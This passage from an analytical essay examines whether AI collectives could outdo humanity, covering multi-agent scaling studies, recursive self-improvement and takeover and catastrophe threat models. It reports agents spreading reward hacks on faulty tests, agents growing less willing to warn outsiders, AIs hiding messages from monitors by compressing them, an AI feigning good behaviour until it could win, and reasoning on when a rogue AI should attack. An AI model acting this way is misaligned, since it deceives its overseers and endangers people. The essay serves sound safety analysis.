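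Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to how the earlier paper measured similarity. It compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, so they leave open whether the hivemind is real. But they found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, which suggests that an organiser could get more out of a thousand copies by giving them different instructions.

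### When adding agents helps

Experiments show that the performance of AI agent teams depends heavily on the task. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law by giving teams of one to five agents 20 programming subtasks, of which 18 were independent in one version and 16 depended on one another in another.

Under Amdahl's law, five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work is parallel. The typical speedup across teams on these tasks was about 2.2. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the limit than teams of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. On the highly sequential tasks, adding agents produced almost no speedup.

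Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, asked whether teams also produce better results. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and type of task, and gave both sides the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. On average the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results varied enormously:

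| Task | Teams compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% better |
| Common office tasks | 11% worse to 6% better |
| Fixing software bugs | 2% to 15% worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% worse |

In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent can make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone and craft the wall. Teams of agents assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and they spent much of their budget on discussion.

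Teams of agents tended to do worse than one agent on tasks that one agent already completed more than about 45% of the time. This is only a rule of thumb, because the statistical model behind it explains less than 40% of the variation in results. It makes sense that teams have less to gain when one agent usually succeeds, but the pattern might not hold on harder tasks or with newer models.

Comparing answers before combining them also mattered. Agents that worked separately and skipped this check succeeded at 37% of tasks, compared with 47% for a single agent. Teams whose agents talked to each other did about as well as the single agent, but Kim and colleagues project that a team of ten would need about 157 turns of reasoning where one agent needs seven.

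These results are less reassuring than they seem because the budgets were equal, so they show only that splitting a fixed amount of computing among several agents often wastes it. A developer who can run a million copies has far more computing in total. How much the additional copies would contribute remains an open question, since Kim and colleagues tested at most nine agents.

Other experiments also find that small teams do best, though the best size varies. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents developing applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) reports that larger teams generally did better, but a team of three agents sometimes beat a team of five. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as teams grew, while token use increased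 with the square of team size. On logic problems, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, fell by 27% when the number of agents rose from one to eight.

A person joining a company has usually spent years learning to work with others. Most of these agents had no comparable practice, so their failures may result more from how developers trained them than from limits on what copies can do together.

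### Training a model to be an organisation

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained a model for teamwork. The company put copies of the model into small organisations, in which one copy acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight others. The copies shared files and a message board. They all received the same reward, based on the organisation's result, and a time limit made working in parallel worthwhile.

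On a set of very hard mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight hires. The organisation beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 percentage points higher across all 16, but it didn't help with coding. Two other models did worse on most benchmarks when Zarov and colleagues put them in the same kind of organisation without the training. Copies of a model can therefore be bad at working together and get better at it, as Woolley's account of human groups would suggest.

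Much of the benefit came from doing more thinking rather than from working together. A single agent that could write as many tokens as the whole organisation closed about four-fifths of the gap, but took about three times as long. Eight copies working independently, with a selector choosing among their answers, also reached similar average scores, but took nearly twice as long as the organisation. The organisation's speed would be merely convenient for many jobs, but finishing three times as fast could decide the outcome of a conflict.

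More hires didn't always help. On research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, organisations with four hires scored 0.198 on average, compared with 0.185 for a single agent and 0.181 for organisations with eight hires. These differences are small, but there is no sign that eight hires did better than four, or better than a single agent.

The copies also spent more time coordinating as their organisations grew, from 12% of working time with one hire to 30% with eight. If every copy must keep in touch with every other and each contact takes 2% of its time, copies in a group of 51 spend all their time communicating. If they communicate through a hierarchy instead, they spend an average of only about 4%, though a manager may become overloaded. Avalon's organisations developed hierarchies during training. The share of lead engineers among new hires rose from about 1% to 11% on software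 projects, and other copies increasingly tested and reviewed what the lead engineer built.

Zarov and colleagues estimate β for the amount of code an organisation writes:

| Type of task | β | Code from eight hires compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| All long tasks | 0.41 | 2.3 times |
| Open-ended tasks | 0.66 | 3.9 times |
| Tasks with one answer or a fixed specification | 0.31 | 1.9 times |

These are some of the few direct estimates of β for AI teams, but lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and a better organisation might write fewer of them. The count of copies also leaves out the chief executive, which would produce an apparent β of about 0.73 even if output were exactly proportional to the total number of copies. Even without these problems, it would be reckless to extend a trend from eight copies to a million.

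According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group of agents that found the company's September solution had about 10,000 members running at once. Over 88 hours, the group sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents seem to have done most of their thinking separately.

OpenAI staff suggested different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, encouraged them to try different approaches and used another AI system to pass the best ideas between groups. This was a sensible way to reduce shared errors, but it meant that people did some of the organising. OpenAI also didn't report how well a hundred agents would have done on the same problem with more time. The project therefore shows that 10,000 agents can work together successfully, but not how much the last 9,000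 added.

### One mind or many

Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, proposed treating a large group of cooperating AIs as a single AGI. Like Katja Grace, he attributed humanity's dominance to culture rather than individual cleverness. He expected something similar with AI even if a developer trained only one system, because there would be strong reasons to copy it and let the copies share what they learned.

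Ngo compared such a collective with a single AI that could do the same amount of high-level work. The collective might be easier to understand, because its members would have to exchange messages, and people could read these and limit how much the members sent. It could also reorganise itself more easily than a single mind could redesign its own parts. But the parts of a single mind would work together more efficiently, which is why he thought a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much cleverer than two ordinary people.

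A collective might be harder to retrain, because it is difficult to tell which member deserves credit for a shared result. Zarov and colleagues' work makes this problem look less serious, since they gave every copy the same reward and performance still improved, at least with up to nine copies. Ngo also thought a collective would probably be less single-minded, because its members might have different goals. But he thought competition among them could push the group towards dangerous behaviour. He didn't conclude that either kind of AI was safer in general.

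Commenting on *AGIs as collectives*, Donald Hobson objected that if people limited the length of the AIs' messages, the AIs would compress them, and well-compressed text looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code. He also doubted that there was a sharp line between one AI and many, since copies might share a network but have different memories, or share a memory up to the moment of copying and then diverge.

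Hobson's second point is a good reason not to base a threshold on the number of AIs. Ten thousand agents solving one problem could count as a team or as one system that thinks in parallel, and what they can do is the same either way.

### General ability from narrower agents

Ngo assumed that every member of the collective would be generally intelligent. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), suggests instead that general ability could first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it but have different skills and tools. The paper calls this a "patchwork AGI".

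Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse trends, while a coordinator assigns the work and writes the summary. None of the agents could produce the report alone. The researchers expect economic incentives to favour such networks, because using the most capable model for every task is expensive and businesses often prefer a cheaper one that is good enough.

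They also think AI groups have advantages over human organisations. Agents can exchange information very quickly, a coordinator can deal directly with every member, and copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims. The coordination experiments give reason to doubt that these advantages make large groups efficient, since agents now communicate mostly by writing and reading text.

A patchwork AGI might emerge without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that regularly solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough kinds of work to count as general. The change could be gradual, or sudden when somebody introduces better software for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would also count a network that includes people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow or physical jobs.

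The financial example is a good choice because Kim and colleagues' teams also did best in finance. Their results on mixing models are less encouraging. In a small test of 13 mixed teams on web research, mixed teams with a coordinator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Those without a coordinator scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

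A network can only combine skills that at least one member has. If every available model is bad at judging whether a research project is worthwhile, an agent that needs help with that can get it only from a person. A patchwork of models is therefore most plausible where the gaps come from missing tools or information, and least plausible where all models share the same weakness.

Where cooperation works, a group of agents could do a whole job before any single agent could. Developers who tested each agent separately would miss this. To reduce the danger, Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping networks of agents in controlled markets, cut off from the open internet and real financial systems. They also propose recording what each agent does and having humans check its actions before they affect anything outside those markets.

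### Does bad behaviour spread?

Similarity makes copies worse at correcting one another and could make it easier for them to misbehave together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to test how cheating spreads among them.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Under the instructions, agents could not write code just to satisfy the tests and had to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed the faulty test or by reporting the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

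Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its copies worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also let agents see a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat looks like permission, which agents often gave as their reason. Vaid also suggests that seeing a cheat shows agents how to pass a test that every correct program fails, which would explain why some copied even rejected cheats.

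Vaid tested how far one cheat could spread in networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. After three more rounds, the share of cheaters had risen from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if a check had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the same cheat had no label.

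Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every other model Vaid tested became more likely to cheat after seeing one. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

This is strong evidence that an agent can behave well alone and badly in a group, but only indirect evidence about AIs acting together against people. The agents didn't need a common plan, because each one cheated on its own task and could do so whether or not the others joined in. Unlike human plotters, they also didn't need to hide from an overseer or trust one another with a secret.

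The agents' reasons also suggest that they weren't rebelling. Many seem to have cheated because they thought it was acceptable, and a clear sign that people disapproved might have stopped some of them. In one experiment, a single line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. The habit didn't always last, either, and when the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

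Even so, the experiments weaken one argument against AIs acting together, that they would have to recruit one another in secret. Bad behaviour spread through ordinary shared work, without any recruiting. Nearly every copy of the model responded to an accepted cheat in the same way. Copies that uniform would not need to conspire to take power, but their response to a faulty programming test doesn't show that they would respond as uniformly to a chance to take power.

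Zarov and colleagues also tested their trained organisations in scenarios involving more serious misconduct. No agents took control from humans when they had the chance, none joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But as training went on, agents in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios became less likely to tell people outside the organisation what was happening.

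Zarov and colleagues suspect that this happened because training rewarded the organisation's results and never rewarded reporting to outsiders, but they haven't isolated the cause. Their model is also much less capable than the best models. If stronger systems showed the same tendency, people couldn't rely on honest copies to warn them about dishonest ones, even if most copies were honest. The researchers plan to test whether rewarding agents for such reports would help.

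## How soon would collective superiority follow individual human-level ability?

A million copies of an AI might cooperate too poorly to outperform humanity but still be able to design a better AI. On this view, the individual threshold matters mainly because AI that can replace AI researchers would soon produce AI that surpasses everyone together. The time between the two thresholds could be as short as a year.

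### The research feedback loop

Good's ultraintelligent machine designed its successor by itself. In current versions of his argument, a company's AI takes over the work of the company's researchers bit by bit:

1. Researchers hand coding and experiments to AI, and get more done.
2. The extra research produces the next model sooner.
3. The next model can do more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still.
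4. Eventually AI does all the research, and people no longer limit its speed.
5. Every improvement now gives the company more AI researchers, or better ones, and they find the next improvement.

This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez of the careers group 80,000 Hours explains that each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one.

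AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* calls the fastest version a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves vastly within months or years, mostly because developers use computing power more efficiently. This would not require building new power stations or chip factories first.

An AI needs a narrower range of abilities to start the loop of AI improving AI than to match one person. An AI that can't negotiate a contract or plan a wedding could still start the loop if it can do AI research. But it has to be able to do every important part of that research, because any step that still requires a person will delay the rest.

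Even with no people in the loop, progress might slow down, because later improvements may be harder to find. Suppose every doubling of the total research done so far produces r doublings of software efficiency, meaning the number of equally able copies that a fixed set of chips can run. Suppose also that n copies do research n^β times as fast as one, as in the formula for diminishing returns in the previous section. Each doubling of efficiency then takes this many times as long as the one before:

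2^(1/r − β)

Progress accelerates if r × β is more than 1 and slows down if it is less. With r at 2 and β at 1, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before.

Sceptics mostly doubt that β could be close to 1. AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, and a company that doubles its researchers without buying chips has no extra chips for experiments. If β is 0.4, doubling the researchers speeds up research by only 32%, and the same r of 2 no longer produces an explosion.

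The table assumes the first doubling takes four months. The last column shows how long it would take to go from 1.6 million copies (the earlier example for one training run) to 8 billion, or one for every person alive.

| Assumptions | Each doubling compared with the last | 32 times as many copies | 5,000 times as many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2, β = 1 | 0.71 times as long | 11 months | 13 months |
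| r = 1, β = 1 | equally long | 20 months | 4 years |
| r = 2, β = 0.4 | 1.07 times as long | 23 months | 6 years |
| r = 0.5, β = 1 | twice as long | 10 years | 1,700 years |

These numbers are illustrative. Efficiency can't keep doubling forever, and a company would buy more chips, which would shorten the gaps in the slower rows. Developers might also use the gains to make each copy more capable instead of running more copies. Still, the table shows why informed people disagree so much. The first and third rows differ only in how much a shortage of experiments holds researchers back, but the gap between the thresholds is one year in the first and six years in the third.

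*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares this sensitivity to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one more on average, and runs away if each releases slightly more than one. Adding a little uranium is enough to go from the first case to the second. The supplement also suggests that something similar happened in human evolution, since our brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzees' brains but otherwise have much the same structure. This comparison is weaker because, as the critics of individual intelligence point out, much of the gain in human ability came from culture.

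### How fast has AI crossed the human range?

*The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, argues that AI won't stay at human level for long, partly because of the feedback loop and partly because there is nothing special about that level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Evolution couldn't enlarge the human brain much further without making the birth canal too wide for walking upright, but a developer can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

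The essay also claims, based on history, that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human. Its main example is Go. In about a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

A critic in the essay's comments replied that this was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and recognising dogs in pictures. The critic said it was roughly true of Go, but only if "doing Go at all" meant beating a professional. A defender of the essay admitted that the passage was hyperbolic and proposed a milder version, that people usually can't compete with AI a handful of years after it becomes competitive with professionals.

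The milder version is much closer to the record:

| Task | AI near the level of skilled people | AI at or beyond the best | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beat a grandmaster in a tournament, 1988 | beat the world champion in a match, 1997 | 8.5 years |
| Go | beat a professional without a handicap, October 2015 | beat the top-ranked player, May 2017 | 19 months |
| Programming contests | did about as well as the median contestant, February 2022 | solved more problems than any team at the world finals, September 2025 | 3.6 years |
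| Mathematics | silver-medal standard at the olympiad for school students, July 2024 | helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 28 months |

The starting points aren't equivalent, and an earlier one would make the crossing look much slower. Chess took 30 years to go from amateur level to world champion, counting from 1967, when a program first beat a person in a tournament. Go programs also spent decades at amateur level. But the relevant period for the gap between the thresholds begins when AI reaches a skilled person's level, and it lasted less than four years in three of these four cases.

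MIRI's most dramatic example is AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that went from knowing nothing about Go to surpassing every human in three days by playing nearly five million games against itself. AI research has no equivalent to this fast self-play, because testing an idea often means training a model, and many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

A program that surpasses the best human player can still have weaknesses. In 2023, an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding its stones in a way it failed to detect. Any AI that tried to take power would face opponents looking for such weaknesses, although it could look for theirs too.

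All four cases are also single tasks with clear results. They suggest that AI will surpass the best individual researchers within a few years of matching ordinary ones, if research resembles these tasks. But except on tasks like playing Go or proving a theorem, an AI that surpasses the best person still has further to go before it surpasses everyone working together.

### What AI companies report

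OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

According to OpenAI's November figures, the intern, working alone, succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Its success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

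The results by type of work are more informative about the loop, since the weakest part may limit the whole:

| Type of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

The middle rows on communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and cover August to October.

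People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra to a person, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep this lead for much longer, but others complained that agents lack "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running.

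By October, each OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a person's, that would have been like multiplying the company's research staff several times over within months, but its research evidently hasn't sped up that much. In September, OpenAI warned that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' effort, and that computing power might become a tighter limit as other limits eased.

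The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on a broad set of benchmarks since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

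This is the first good sign that the loop has started, but it is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out that progress may also have been unusually slow in the years before, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check METR's reasoning for themselves.

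Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, but comparing it with the company's actual progress gives a rough idea of β. If AI multiplied research labour by 12 and made progress only 1.7 times as fast, β would be about 0.2, and r would have to be nearly 5 for progress to accelerate without more chips. If the employees exaggerated and the true gain was threefold, β would be about 0.5, and an r slightly above 2 would be enough. The polls therefore don't show whether an explosion is likely, but they do suggest that making individuals more productive is much easier than speeding up a whole company.

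### Forecasts of the next steps

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived the figure of 1.7 from METR's results. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, and track three milestones on the way to superintelligence.

An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

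The Superhuman AI Researcher is already a collective threshold within one field, since the comparison is with a whole team. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is compared with only one expert at a time. An AI could reach both milestones and still not surpass humanity as a whole, although it would probably have millions of copies to help it do so.

In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Their methods, which include extending recent trends in research judgement, in employees' reported productivity and in the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI can do, produce dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

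The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several depend on METR's estimate and others on Anthropic's reports about itself. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.4 than 2, much of the case for 2027 weakens at once. The forecasters' record also calls for caution. In August, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

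AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario AI 2027, has moved its forecast dates a long way, both later and earlier. By December 2025, its model put the Automated Coder in May 2031 and superintelligence about three years later, in July 2034, according to the Japanese technology editor 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. He attributes the delay to physical limits in the new model, such as shortages of power and chips. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

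The gap between milestones may be easier to forecast than the dates, because it depends less on when the process starts. In August the AI Futures Project made very fast transitions less likely in its forecasting model, because a company must train a new AI model before it can benefit from most software improvements. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, went further and gave a 25% chance that unknown sequential steps would make the transition from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI take at least six months. He also thought automating chip design and production would make transitions of five years or more quite unlikely.

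All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. That may prove wrong, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, oppose it.

### What people could do with the time

MIRI thinks that the length of the gap hardly affects the outcome. Its argument requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, whether that takes months or decades. The critic in the comments disagreed, arguing that if AIs about as able as people exist for several years before stronger ones arrive, everybody will be able to see what is happening, and people could use these AIs to do safety research, improve computer security and watch over other AIs. The critic guessed that three years of this would make a takeover about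 a third as likely.

One of MIRI's defenders answered with the analogy of a city that raises a dragon. However much its people learn from the young dragon, they can't be sure how it will behave once it is strong enough to burn the city down, and they get only one chance to find out. The defender argued that this is true whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade. The critic accepted that some risk would remain, but didn't see why the lessons should usually fail to carry over, since a machine built in America generally works in Australia even though nobody tested it there.

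The critic is right that time helps, because a defence that works on nearly the strongest AI is more likely to work on the strongest than an untested defence is. But unlike the dragon, an AI that wanted power would have a reason to behave well until it could win, so its good behaviour while it was weak would be poor evidence of how it would behave later. Researchers would therefore gain the most from three years by learning to detect such an AI, rather than by collecting examples of AIs that behaved well.

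They would also have to be willing to stop when they found one. In July 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra further because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI acted quickly, but restricting one model mostly moved the research to other models. A slowdown meant to lengthen the gap would have to restrict the computing power itself.

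If the gap is long, much of the preparation can wait until human-level AI exists, because that AI could do a lot of it. Companies could test their controls on it for years, and governments could see which jobs and institutions it changed. The main danger would be that people gradually handed over control during that time, as Jenner described.

If the gap is short, the same plan fails, and security, monitoring and any agreement to slow down have to be ready before AI can do most AI research. The pace of that research is a better warning than AI's performance at other jobs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Waiting for a clearer sign could use up most of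 the time left to prepare. In the fastest row of the table above, 1.6 million copies grow to only about 51 million in the first 11 months, then to 8 billion in the next two or three months.

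## How much superiority does it take to seize control or cause a catastrophe?

Seizing control and causing mass deaths require different abilities. An AI able to kill millions of people might still be unable to rule the survivors, and taking control wouldn't require the ability to kill everyone. Two people who agree about what AI can do could therefore disagree about whether it is dangerous, if one fears that it will seize power and the other fears that it will cause a plague.

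### Domination and disaster

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for "complete world domination", is a high standard. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, thought it left out too much. An AI could launch an attack that destroys most of humanity and itself. That would be a catastrophe, even though the AI never dominated anyone and so never had a decisive strategic advantage.

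For this reason Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, also uses a lower standard, which he calls a major strategic advantage. An AI meets it if its advantages are "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill at least 10 million people.

Ten million people are about one in 800 of those alive, and killing that many doesn't necessarily take intelligence. The Black Death killed about 200 million, according to Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Domination and extinction are much harder to achieve:

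| Outcome | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe | get one very destructive attack past the defences |
| World domination | defeat or win over every serious opponent, then stay in control |
| Extinction | reach every community on Earth, including isolated ones |

One outcome can also lead to another. In *Some conceptual highlights*, a summary of the chapter, Sotala warns that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so that the next AI to escape control does even more damage.

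### Reasons to attack early

If only one AI expected to be able to take over the world one day, it would seem to have good reason to wait until it was sure of winning. Sotala points out that waiting is riskier if there is more than one such AI, because the longer one of them prepares, the more likely another is to move first.

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over now, and its chance grows by five percentage points a year. With no rivals, it could wait 19 years and be certain of success. But if there is a 20% chance each year that a rival will take over first, the AI does best to attack after three or four years, when an attack would have only a 20% to 25% chance of success. Allowing for the risk that a rival has already won, its overall chance is about 10%, and waiting longer would lower it.

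In this example, at least three out of four attacks fail, and a failed attack could still kill millions. Sotala describes a world in which many AIs rebel despite poor prospects because they expect those prospects to get worse. He adds that some might only be trying to act more freely or to stop a stronger AI from taking over, without wanting to rule themselves.

Weak early attempts could give people the experience that Grace hoped for, but only if AIs first tried something like stealing money rather than releasing a virus. Either way, if a company checks only whether its AI could conquer the world, the first attack may come before the AI has that ability.

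### Means and defences

Sotala calls the abilities that would let an AI do great damage "crucial capabilities", and concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and manipulating people. He can't say how good an AI would have to be at any of them, because that depends on the defenders. An engineered virus that would devastate a world without vaccines might do little harm in a world that could produce a vaccine within days. The required level can therefore rise, or fall if people neglect their defences.

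Some positions would let an attacker cause a catastrophe without any unusual ability. As Sotala notes, whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. An AI with the same authority would also need only that level of intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a Soviet submarine crew came close to firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The submarine had lost radio contact, American ships were dropping small depth charges nearby, and the crew didn't know whether war had begun. Firing the torpedo required the consent of the captain and the political officer, and both agreed. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders. The outcome depended on who was on the submarine and what authority each man had, and a cleverer captain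 might also have agreed to fire.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise count an AI's resources and delegated authority as part of its power. An AI might get that authority without fighting for it. Sotala suggests that owners could release one to make money, to commit crimes, because they thought it deserved freedom or because they were confident it was safe. It could also have control in practice while officially only giving advice. If a company's AI adviser had never been wrong, few managers would risk their jobs by ignoring it. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, adds that an AI that had gradually gained power like this could later find a way to become much more powerful.

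AI could also make a catastrophe more likely without surpassing any expert, by helping more people do what experts can. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a deadly pandemic in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 3%. If AI assistants raised the number of capable people to 300,000, that chance would be about 26%.

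The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and people who needed an AI's help would probably fail more often than trained scientists. But some people would try. The cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world but lacked the ability. In 1995 its members released a poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800.

### Why "human-level" is a poor guide

If position and a few abilities matter so much, when AI becomes dangerous may have little to do with when it matches people at everything. One critic of the term "human-level AI" argues that an AI's lack of an ability is reassuring only if the AI would need that ability to cause harm. People are very good at recognising faces, for example, but an AI could be bad at it and still win a war.

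When chess programs first beat the best players, the critic suggests, grandmasters probably still had better intuition about the game. The programs won because they could search far more moves. An AI doing research might similarly make up for poor judgement by trying every promising idea and keeping those that worked.

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to catastrophes. An AI that could hack computer systems or create biological weapons would be a serious threat even if it couldn't iron a shirt.

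An AI can also use some abilities to gain others. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on cognitive superpowers, gives the example of an AI that uses its skill at AI research to improve its social skills. An AI that is good at research and has the computing power to use its findings may therefore soon gain abilities it lacks today.

The critic would replace "human-level" with a separate threshold for each thing people worry about, such as speeding up AI research, threatening a takeover or transforming the economy. A reader largely agreed, but replied that people need a shorthand and most already understand "human-level". That is a fair reason to use the term in conversation, but familiarity is a poor reason to base a safety test on it.

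However, it is easy to hide a weakness in chess, because the rules never change and a player can't win by shutting the opponent down. An AI that launches a single surprise attack may need only one great strength, whereas an AI that wants to stay in power has to deal with every weakness its opponents find, like the one the amateur found in the Go program. Uneven ability is therefore more likely to be enough for a catastrophe than for lasting control.

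### Three conquests

An AI might still be able to take lasting control with much less power than the rest of the world combined. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued this in an essay for AI Impacts about three European commanders of the early 16th century. He was responding to people who thought the AI would have to be more powerful than everyone else together.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec Empire and its several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs then drove him out of the city and inflicted heavy losses on his army, but he returned in 1521 and captured it.

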